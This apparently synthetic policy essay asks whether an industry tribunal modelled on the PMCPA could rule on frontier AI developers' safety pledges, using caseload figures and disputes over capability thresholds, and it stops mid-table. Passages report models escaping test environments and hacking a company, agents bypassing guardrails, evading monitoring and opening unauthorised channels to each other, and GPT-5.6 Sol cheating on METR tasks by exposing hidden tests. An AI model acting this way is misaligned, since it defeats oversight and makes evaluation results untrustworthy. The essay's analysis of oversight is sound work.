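# Whether industry tribunals can judge frontier AI developers' safety commitments

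## What industry tribunals do, and why frontier AI has none

An industry tribunal is a body that an industry sets up to rule on complaints against its members under a shared code. Drug makers and advertisers, among others, run such tribunals. They are private, and the members agree to the code, pay the costs and accept the penalties. Often a state regulator can step in if a company refuses.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no industry tribunal to hear claims that one of them broke a safety promise. Several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, have published promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Whether a tribunal could work for them depends partly on what tribunals do in practice, which a routine case from the British drug industry helps show.

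### One complaint, from newsletter to ruling

A professional network for doctors in the UK emailed a newsletter with a section that carried content from several drug companies, including Merck Serono. A health professional complained to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), the industry's own complaints body, that this was disguised promotion, meaning advertising that readers might not recognise as such. The PMCPA's *Health professional v Merck Serono Limited* gives the outcome, and its *Annual Report 2025* sets out the procedure.

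When the email was sent, drug companies in the UK already worked under a Code of Practice that belongs to their trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). The complainant cited clauses 3.6 and 15.6, which deal with disguised promotion and applied to every company in the newsletter.

A case preparation manager on the PMCPA's staff reads each complaint first and decides whether it should go ahead. Of 192 complaints against drug companies in 2025, the managers stopped 73 before contacting the company and another 19 after the company had replied, often because the complainant had offered too little evidence. The manager can also name clauses for the company to answer, and presumably did so with Clause 5.1, on maintaining high standards, in the Merck Serono case. The manager may not sit on the panel that decides the case.

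The company then replies to the complaint or refuses the PMCPA's jurisdiction. If it refuses, the complaint goes to the state regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which considers it under the law, specifically the Human Medicines Regulations. The MHRA's *Promotion of a Prescription-Only Medicine by Vertex Pharmaceuticals Incorporated* (2024) reports one such case, in which an anonymous health professional objected to a LinkedIn post about a newly authorised medicine.

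If the case goes ahead, at least two members of the Code of Practice Panel decide it by majority vote on evidence from both sides. The complainant must show that a breach is more likely than not (the balance of probabilities). The Panel reached consistent findings in three similar cases. It found Merck Serono in breach of Clauses 3.6 and 15.6 but not 5.1. The PMCPA's *Health professional v Accord Healthcare*, which seems to come from the same complaint, has the same three findings. Pfizer had content in two of the emails, and the PMCPA's *Allegations regarding promotional emails from a professional network for doctors* lists two breaches each of Clauses 3.6 and 15.6 and none of 5.1.

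Either side may appeal. An independent lawyer chairs the Appeal Board, which also has up to eight other independent members and up to eight senior drug-company executives. The independent members must outnumber the executives on every case. Of the 119 cases that went ahead from complaints received in 2024, the parties appealed 14, and eight of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Companies brought 13 of the 14 appeals.

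A company in breach must sign an undertaking to stop at once and take all possible steps to prevent a repeat. It also pays a charge based on the number of matters on which it lost, and the PMCPA publishes a report of the case. The Appeal Board can also order an audit, the recovery of material or a corrective statement, publicly reprimand the company, or report it to the ABPI's board, which can suspend or expel it. Complaints received in 2024 led to two reprimands and two audits, but the Appeal Board has reported no company to the ABPI over any complaint received since 2022.

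According to the PMCPA's web page *2025 Annual Report*, complaints received in 2024 most often took 48 to 56 weeks to complete, in a period when the authority was working through a backlog. A case counts as complete only once the time for appeal has passed or the Appeal Board has ruled, and any company in breach has returned its signed undertaking.

Advertising has similar bodies. Ireland's Advertising Standards Authority takes complaints from the public, organisations and government departments, and its independent Complaints Council decides them. The Authority's May bulletin, *Recent Complaint Decisions* (2026), lists 23 complaints that the Council upheld in full and one that it rejected.

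### Four jobs that people confuse

Judging complaints is one of four jobs that a body overseeing an industry might do. The questions below show how the jobs differ, first for medicines and then for AI.

| Job | For a prescription medicine | For a frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | What counts as disguised promotion? | Which capabilities are dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards? |
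| Testing products | Is the medicine safe, and does it work? | Does this model have one of those capabilities? |
| Auditing conduct | Do the company's procedures keep its promotion within the code? | Did the company run the tests and install the safeguards that it promised? |
| Judging disputes | Did this newsletter breach Clause 3.6? | Did this release break the company's published pledge? |

The PMCPA does three of these jobs. It drafts changes to the code, audits companies and judges complaints, but it does not test medicines. In 2025 it issued 161 rulings but carried out only one audit.

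A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government supervisor. Its tribunal is only one department. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every US brokerage firm must join. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA writes rules subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), examines and investigates its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member that loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants Congress to create an SRO for AI.

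A tribunal depends on whoever does the other three jobs. The doctor who complained about the newsletter needed only the newsletter as evidence. An outsider who suspects that a developer misjudged a model's abilities usually has no such evidence, because the developer ran the tests and holds the results. A panel with no testers or auditors to call on would have to base its ruling on measurements that the accused company supplied.

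### Safety frameworks, and who decides whether a developer kept its word

The nearest thing frontier AI has to a code is the safety framework, a document published by a developer that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are required. A developer might set a threshold at the point where a model gives real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. It would test each new model for that ability and, if a model reached the threshold, would have to tighten security or restrict access before release. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments and companies endorsed this approach in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

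*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It found that all five share a broad structure but use different terms and procedures. The frameworks often left unstated what the company means by risk, why it set its thresholds where it did, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. These are serious gaps for a judge. The Panel could treat Merck Serono, Accord and Pfizer alike because one clause covered all three, but a ruling on what "high risk" means in one developer's framework would be of little help in interpreting another's.

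The companies mostly decide for themselves whether they have met their commitments. As of October 2025, according to Ziosi and colleagues, Anthropic's framework had its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive jointly make the final decision on whether certain measures were sufficient, and share their plans with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI relied on an internal Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a board committee. Google had an AGI Safety Council, and Microsoft left the decision to executive officers. Several frameworks provided for consulting external experts, and OpenAI's mentioned third-party evaluations, but each company still chose how much to disclose.

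A company can also change its promise. Thomas writes that by April 2026 Anthropic had abandoned its guarantee about the safety of new model releases, on the ground that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Merck Serono cannot change Clause 3.6 in this way. Better judging would not solve the problem of companies changing their promises, because a tribunal can only hold a company to the text in force.

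Frontier AI has no tribunal partly because there is no common code for one to apply, and partly because no industry body has jurisdiction over all the developers. Every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates the industry's work on risk management. Thomas regards it as a "proto-SRO" that lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Its members are also planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A drug company that refuses to accept the PMCPA's authority has to deal with the MHRA. The United States had no federal agency that could fill the MHRA's role for AI, so Thomas's plan has to include a new one.

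### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a new set of promises by developers that again left open who would enforce them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

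The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that developers individually pledged to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, set up mechanisms to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a public repository, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

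Much of this would help a future tribunal, because it bears on standards, testing and evidence, but it leaves open who would judge disputes. If a signatory turned away an outside evaluator it considered unqualified, for example, someone would have to decide who counts as qualified and what follows if the company was wrong. The Canadian news site BetaKit reported that it was not yet clear how the commitments would be enforced. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué specified neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime. Stanciuc reported that the declaration set no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked teeth. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, said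 he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

He wants regulators. A tribunal is a different remedy, and there is a reasonable argument that it is the wrong one.

### The argument against a tribunal

1. Industry tribunals work where members are many, cases are frequent and low in stakes, and members share a reputation.
2. Frontier AI has few developers, who would probably have few disputes with high stakes, and who may not share a reputation.
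3. Therefore industry tribunals fit frontier AI badly.

The way the PMCPA runs gives the first premise some support. Having many companies makes it easier to find judges with no interest in the outcome. The PMCPA found 31 companies in breach over complaints received in 2024, so an appeal can draw on executives from firms that have nothing to do with the case. Frequent cases build skill and precedent (earlier rulings that guide later, similar cases), and the authority now batches similar complaints so that Panel members with the right background take them together. The stakes are also low, so a company that has to withdraw an email and pay a charge has little reason to fight the whole system.

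When companies share a reputation, one company's failure damages trust in the whole industry, which gives rivals a reason to fund this system and report each other. The PMCPA's chief executive calls self-regulation "a privilege", and an industry can lose a privilege collectively. But competing companies brought only nine of the 100 complaints that went ahead in 2025, while health professionals brought 61.

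Frontier AI looks different in most of these respects. Thomas contrasts FINRA's more than 3,000 members with "perhaps, a dozen" for an AI body, and he also warns that a body with few members loses the peer pressure that deters defection. He adds that a catastrophic harm may be irreversible before any court can assess it. A complaints procedure that begins after release and takes most of a year could also reach its decision too late.

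However, each condition may be helpful without being necessary, because something else might make up for its absence. Premise 1 describes where tribunals do well, and the conclusion follows only if they do well nowhere else. Judges from outside the industry could make up for a small membership, and compulsory membership could make up for the lack of a shared reputation. Thomas adds that a small membership has advantages, since a supervisor could watch a dozen AI developers closely. By contrast, the SEC's commissioners struggle to keep track of rule changes across many organisations, and Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers. High stakes have not ruled out self-regulation either, since the American nuclear industry created a self-regulatory organisation after the Three Mile Island accident.

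That reply works against any one condition but is weaker against all of them together, because something has to supply the substitutes. In Thomas's proposal, Congress would do so by compelling membership and setting up an agency with the final say, so his case for a small SRO offers little support for a voluntary tribunal. Some disputes are also much easier to judge than others. A body that could not judge whether a model had crossed a capability threshold might still be able to judge whether its developer had published a promised test report.

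## Estimating how many disputes there would be, and of what kind

A panel that ruled on late test reports or disputed wording would still need enough cases to learn the job. Established bodies publish how many disputes they receive each year. Nobody keeps such a count for frontier AI, so any estimate has to start from the disputes that have become public since the beginning of 2025.

### The caseloads of three established bodies

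The PMCPA received 262 complaints in 2025. Seventy of them had nothing to do with a drug company, and 100 of the rest went ahead, compared with 119 in 2024 and 130 in 2023. Most cases contain several allegations. The complaints from 2024 led to rulings on 698 matters, almost six for each case that went ahead.

In the United States, the National Advertising Division (NAD), run by the non-profit BBB National Programs, judges whether advertisers can support their claims. The NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, of which 24 dealt with compliance, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Competitors brought 106 cases, the NAD's own staff opened 34 after monitoring the market, public-interest groups brought three and consumers brought none.

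FINRA's disciplinary process is larger, but its size depends on what one counts. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 730 new disciplinary actions for 2024, the last year in the series. That figure includes settlements, minor rule violations and matters that FINRA resolved on behalf of stock exchanges. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, working from FINRA's monthly reports, news releases and databases, counted 552 actions for 2024 and 431 for 2025 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). A second firm, CSG Law, found a similar fall of about 23% (InvestmentNews, *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*, 2026).

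Very few of these actions reach a ruling after a hearing. FINRA's *Office of Hearing Officers' Decisions and Orders* lists eight disciplinary decisions between 13 April and 20 October 2026, three of them by default. At that pace, FINRA's hearing panels would decide about ten contested cases a year.

| Body | Cases coming in | Cases decided | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMCPA | 262 complaints in 2025, of which 100 went ahead | 161 rulings issued in 2025 | 14 of the 119 cases from 2024 |
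| NAD | 185 in 2025, counting those still pending | 143 closed in 2025 | 16 in 2025, counting those still pending |
| FINRA | 730 new actions in 2024 | 8 disciplinary decisions in about six months of 2026 | 2 of those 8 |

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms, so 730 actions in a year is a little under one for every four firms. If a dozen AI developers faced actions at the same rate, their tribunal would open fewer than three a year. The comparison is loose because many of FINRA's actions concern individual brokers, and it supervises 630,000 of them.

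The ten contested decisions are the more useful number. Even FINRA's hearing docket is short enough that a small AI tribunal might one day match it. But FINRA's hearings depend on a great deal of other work. In 2025, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), its staff carried out 970 routine examinations of firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. They also barred 187 people and expelled one firm. By the time a case reaches a hearing, people who do this every day have collected the evidence and framed the charge.

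### What frequent cases supply

Precedent is the most obvious benefit of hearing many disputes. The NAD urges advertisers to learn from its decisions, and its 2025 conference included a session on how its precedents influence regulators and courts. Precedent also saves work. The PMCPA dropped two complaints from 2024 that it had already referred to its Panel, because another case covered closely similar matters. But a panel can hear fifty disputes a year and build little precedent if each one concerns a different rule.

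Frequent cases also keep panels in practice. The PMCPA's Appeal Board met 11 times in 2025. The authority has recruited more Panel members, partly to depend less on any one person, and the larger team has had time for training. FINRA handles this by mixing permanent and occasional judges. FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions* describes panels of three, with a hearing officer on FINRA's staff as chair and two industry panelists drawn mostly from current and former members of FINRA's committees. An AI tribunal could copy this arrangement, but a permanent chair would have little to do if there were only one case a year.

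Cases can also help pay for the tribunal. In 2025 the PMCPA charged member companies £5,000 for each matter on which they lost and accepted the ruling, and these charges brought in £1.64 million of its £3.06 million income. With only one case a year, a company that lost on six matters, roughly the average number per case, would pay £30,000, about 1% of what the PMCPA spends. Still, this is the easiest of the benefits to replace. FINRA (2026) budgets on the assumption that it will collect no fines, which it can do because member firms pay regular fees.

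Finally, a steady flow of small cases makes it easier for companies to accept rulings against them. The parties accepted, or failed to overturn on appeal, 98% of the Panel's rulings on complaints received in 2024. An unsuccessful appeal raises the PMCPA's charge to £13,000 per matter, still a small expense for a drug company. A company that expects to meet the same panel again, perhaps as the complainant, has a reason to accept a ruling it dislikes. A developer that appeared once in ten years and faced an order to withdraw its main product would have far less reason to do so.

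### Public disputes over safety pledges

Five disputes from 2025 and 2026 show what an AI tribunal might have heard. Each falls mainly into one of four types, though some also involve a second question.

| Developer and date | Complaint | Developer's position | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2025 | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | The release was experimental, and a card followed in April | Late or missing publication |
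| xAI, May 2025 | Missed its own deadline for a final safety framework | Published the framework in August | Late or missing publication |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required | The framework required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods | Disputed wording |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removed its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate | A one-sided promise made little sense while rivals pressed on | Pledge rewritten |
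| OpenAI, July 2026 | Had models that appeared to meet its "Critical" threshold, at which it had promised to halt development | Gave no direct answer while it reviewed the incident | Disputed threshold |

#### Late or missing publication

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, labelled "experimental". About three weeks later it published the model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google answered that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. A panel could check the dates quickly, but it would find it harder to decide whether a model that the public can already use counts as released when its developer calls it an experiment.

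xAI's case was simpler. The company had also signed the Seoul commitments, which asked developers to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. xAI produced a draft that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May that the date had passed, and the final version appeared in August. A tribunal would have had almost nothing to decide except the penalty. It might still have been worth having, because a company that knows a published ruling will follow a missed deadline may take the deadline more seriously.

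#### Disputed wording

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, looks most like ordinary tribunal work. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a threshold in the company's framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. This was a precautionary classification, meaning that OpenAI treated the model as over the threshold because tests could not rule it out.

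The framework attached several safeguards to that level, including some against misalignment, here meaning a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. Nolan (2026) reported the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" but said that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Its safety report for the model spelled out this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

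So a panel would have had to decide whether a High rating in cybersecurity triggered the safeguards by itself and, if not, whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The panel could have answered the first question from the text. On the second, OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work.

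California's Attorney General could take up this dispute under SB 53, a state law in effect since January 2026 that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A violation can cost millions of dollars. When Nolan asked, a representative said that the office was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. A tribunal required to publish its rulings would have to explain how the clause should be read, whereas a prosecutor can quietly drop a complaint without explaining anything.

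#### Disputed threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resulting argument over OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical". A model reaches this threshold if, with no human help, it can find previously unknown security flaws and build working exploits for them across many well-defended systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

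Calvin and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston thought the models appeared to qualify. But Johnston saw room for dispute, because the policy refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the hack may not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold and promised a technical report after its review. A panel that received this complaint in July would have needed the company's logs before it could begin.

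The earlier argument about misalignment safeguards resurfaced at the same time. In February, OpenAI had relied on the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident had reportedly worked by themselves for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. If a panel had ruled on the wording in February, it would have been clear by July whether the test included autonomy.

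#### Pledge rewritten

Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026 raises a different kind of complaint. Critics could fairly say that the company had gone back on its word, but a tribunal that could apply only the text in force would have found no breach unless Anthropic had failed to follow its own amendment procedure. California's law has the same limit. According to Johnston, it requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, which it can change along the way, and be honest about it.

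A panel would also have to turn away some complaints because the developer had made no relevant commitment. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly summary by the law firm Fladgate, reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Supporters of compulsory testing criticised the decision. But testing is voluntary in the UK, so a complainant would first have to identify a commitment that Anthropic had broken.

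### What the numbers imply

The tribunal's caseload would depend heavily on the share of releases that people dispute. If five developers each made four major releases a year, there would be 20 in total. The tribunal would get an average of one case a year if 5% of those releases led to a dispute, and four if 20% did.

If cases arise independently at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a year with no case is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of cases a year. That chance is 37% when the average is one case a year and 2% when it is four.

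A ruling can serve as precedent only when a similar case follows. There are three types of dispute, leaving out rewritten pledges, which usually give a panel nothing to rule on. If there is one case a year and cases are spread evenly across the three types, each type comes up every three years on average, and its second case arrives after an average of six. After five years, there is still about a 50% chance that a given type has not had its second case.

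| | 5% of releases disputed | 20% of releases disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of a year without a case | 37% | 2% |
| Average wait for the second case of a given type | 6 years | 1.5 years |
| Average wait for the second case of a given type against the same developer | 30 years | 7.5 years |

The last row matters because, without a common code, a ruling on one developer's framework seldom carries over to another's. Five developers and three types of dispute make 15 combinations, so at one case a year, the second case in a given combination takes 30 years on average. A common code would bring that back to six years. Agreeing on shared wording would therefore shorten the wait for precedent more than quadrupling the number of disputes would.

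These illustrations rest on rough assumptions. Disputes probably arrive in clusters, because one incident can provoke several complaints and one complaint can lead to several cases. In 2025, for example, one complaint against eight companies became eight cases at the PMCPA. Clustering makes years without disputes more common. If disputes always came in pairs, an average of one dispute a year would mean a 61% chance of having none in a given year. The even split between types is also unlikely, and an uneven one would help, because the most common type would repeat sooner.

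Excluding Anthropic's rewritten pledge, four of the five disputes above arose in the 22 months from January 2025 to October 2026, or about 2.2 a year. At that rate, the chance of a year with no disputes is about 11%. Only two of the four, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, arose directly from a product release. At 20 releases a year, that is just over 5% of releases, which happens to match the lower assumption. The other two arose from a deadline and an incident during testing, so a model that counts only releases misses them.

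The repeated argument about OpenAI's safeguards also fits the averages badly. The same clause in the company's framework came up twice in less than six months. If one case a year were spread evenly across companies and clauses, that repeat would have taken decades. Two events cannot establish a pattern, but more repeats of this kind are plausible, because the same dispute will arise over the next model if nobody clarifies the clause.

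### Whether disputes are few because nobody can bring them

All of these counts are of disputes that arose without a tribunal. Someone who spots a minor lapse today can post about it online or try to interest a journalist, but most minor lapses are not worth an article. The four disputes are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many a tribunal would receive.

The PMCPA's experience suggests that complaint numbers depend heavily on how people find the complaints body. It received an average of 22 complaints a quarter that had nothing to do with drug companies in the first three quarters of 2025, but only four in the last quarter. The authority attributes the fall partly to a new tool on its website that directs people to the right regulator, and partly to stricter enforcement elsewhere against the promotion of weight-loss medicines. If a web page can help cut one kind of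 complaint by about four-fifths, having no page may be suppressing many more complaints.

A tribunal can also look for cases itself. The NAD finds about a fifth of its cases this way, favouring claims that consumers cannot evaluate for themselves and issues that are new to the industry. Both descriptions fit frontier AI. The PMCPA's chief executive can take up a complaint after criticism in the media, which is how most people learned of the five disputes above. With a similar power, an AI tribunal could have opened a case on GPT-5.3-Codex without waiting for anyone to file one.

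The largest potential source of cases is the behaviour of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Fladgate cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. The agents had bypassed guardrails, escaped from test environments, set up unauthorised channels to one another and evaded monitoring. Outsiders' own counts are far smaller. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

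Suppose the larger figure means 20,000 incidents a year. If one in a thousand raised an arguable breach of a safety pledge, a tribunal would have 20 cases. If only one in ten thousand did, it would have two, about as many as already appear in the public record. Nobody outside the companies knows the fraction, but there are reasons to think it is low. A complaint would have to allege that the company failed to do something it had undertaken to do, such as monitor the agent, contain it or report what happened, and an agent slipping past a guardrail is not by itself such a failure. Thousands of incidents may also share one cause, and a sensible panel would treat them as a single case.

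Companies would also have to disclose incidents. Drug companies reported themselves to the PMCPA nine times in 2023 but only four times in 2025, even though the industry has had decades to get used to self-reporting. An AI tribunal that relied on voluntary reports would probably have little to do. A rule requiring developers to report incidents above a stated severity would produce more cases, including cases about late or missing reports.

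If minor lapses did count, the tribunal would need a quick way to handle them, and existing bodies have had mixed success with this. FINRA has a separate category for minor rule violations. The NAD decided 26 of its 143 cases in 2025 on a fast track. The PMCPA introduced an abridged procedure in October 2024 and expected to use it often, but handled only five complaints that way in 2025.

Minor cases would help the tribunal build a staff, working habits and a reputation for fairness, but it is less clear how well they would prepare the panel for hard cases. A hundred rulings on late model cards would do little to prepare it to decide whether a model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack. The NAD similarly puts cases that need complex evidence on a separate track, where BBB National Programs allows 30 business days for a decision after the final meeting instead of the standard 20. Only six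 cases took that track in 2025, but the people who decided them also handled the simpler cases under the same standards of proof. An AI tribunal would benefit from the same overlap.

### A procedure built for rare use

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allows challenge inspections, which its drafters expected states to request rarely, if ever. A member state that suspects another of a breach can ask the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to examine any site on the other's territory, declared or not.

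A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state has no right to refuse. It must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border, and it must give the team access to the site within 108 hours of that arrival. It can negotiate over what the inspectors see, to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it.

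No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW still has inspectors who could carry one out, because it employs them for other work. In the years before the Covid-19 pandemic they made 241 inspections a year at industrial chemical plants, and until 2023 they also watched states destroy their declared stockpiles. The OPCW has rehearsed challenge inspections with member states, and Britain had practised them at its own military sites before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993.

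Practice on routine work seems to carry over to unusual work. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the UK asked the OPCW for technical help, and the OPCW sent a team to collect samples, which its designated laboratories analysed. Its staff have also investigated alleged chemical attacks in Syria since 2014. Both tasks called for skills that a challenge inspection would need, though neither was a challenge inspection.

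An AI tribunal could borrow this design. Its technical staff would spend most of the year checking whether developers had run the tests and published the reports they promised, so they would know the companies' systems before any serious dispute arose. Panels could hold mock hearings on old disputes. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would suit this because the main documents are public and nobody has ruled on it. But the routine checks require an inspectorate. The OPCW has one because governments pay for it and the treaty gives it routine access to plants. A panel of part-time judges with no routine powers could hold the mock hearings but not carry out the checks.

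Skilled inspectors have not been enough to get the procedure used. The United States has repeatedly concluded that Russia was in breach of the convention but has never requested a challenge inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because someone had cleaned the site, the accuser would be embarrassed and the suspect would look innocent. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that, and a threat that no one expects to be carried out may not deter much.

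A tribunal for AI developers would face the same danger if only its members could file complaints. A company that depends on rivals for customers, staff or computing power might hesitate to accuse one of them, even though competitors in advertising bring most of the NAD's cases. The five disputes above suggest that letting outsiders file would be a simple remedy. The Midas Project, which had no such ties to protect, raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex within days of the model's release.

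## Deciding a dispute over a capability threshold

A panel could settle many complaints about late reports or unclear clauses by reading documents. A complaint about a capability threshold is harder, because the panel has to decide what a model can do. Suppose a developer releases a model that it judged to be below one of its thresholds, and a complainant believes that the model is above it. The panel would have five questions to answer:

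1. What do the words of the threshold mean?
2. Which test stands for those words, and what score counts as crossing?
3. Did the test draw out everything that the model can do?
4. How large a margin of error is acceptable?
5. Who has to prove the case, and to what standard?

A panel needs to interpret the threshold's wording before it chooses a test. If it misreads the wording, it will choose the wrong test, and even a precise score on that test won't resolve the dispute.

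### From words to a score

The wording of a capability threshold can leave a lot open. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" in its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened".

In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts gave the model a goal and stepped in only for safety. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The version it attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

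The security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, got more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. According to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have relied on Irregular's results and argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many". OpenAI chose the cautious reading, so nobody had to rule on the question. If a developer disputed the label, the panel would have to decide how many systems count as "many", which is partly a decision about how much risk to accept. A shared code could spare the panel that decision by giving a number or listing the systems.

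Even a clearly worded threshold needs a test to show whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed the real threshold. For biological weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge for this and reports each of Astra's scores in two ways.

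| Test | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Score if refusals count as right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The test of hands-on knowledge is the only one where Astra's score crosses the 80% threshold if refusals and partial answers count as correct. Counting those 16 answers as correct raises its score from 38 to 54 out of 60. Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach 80%, or 10 of those 16. It answered 38 of the other 44 questions correctly (86%), so it would probably have reached the threshold unless it refused the harder questions.

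A panel could follow this argument without knowing any biology, but it would find it much harder to judge whether 80% was the right threshold. On one test for the Critical level in biology, Astra scored 0.528 against an indicative threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI calls preliminary. Astra would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. For three newer tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts, and it still describes setting the threshold as difficult.

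### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

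Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Treating cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

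If a shared code set a threshold at 24 hours, the panel's ruling would depend on how it counted cheating and which side had the burden of proof.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Complainant must show that "over" is more likely than not | Developer must rule out "over" |
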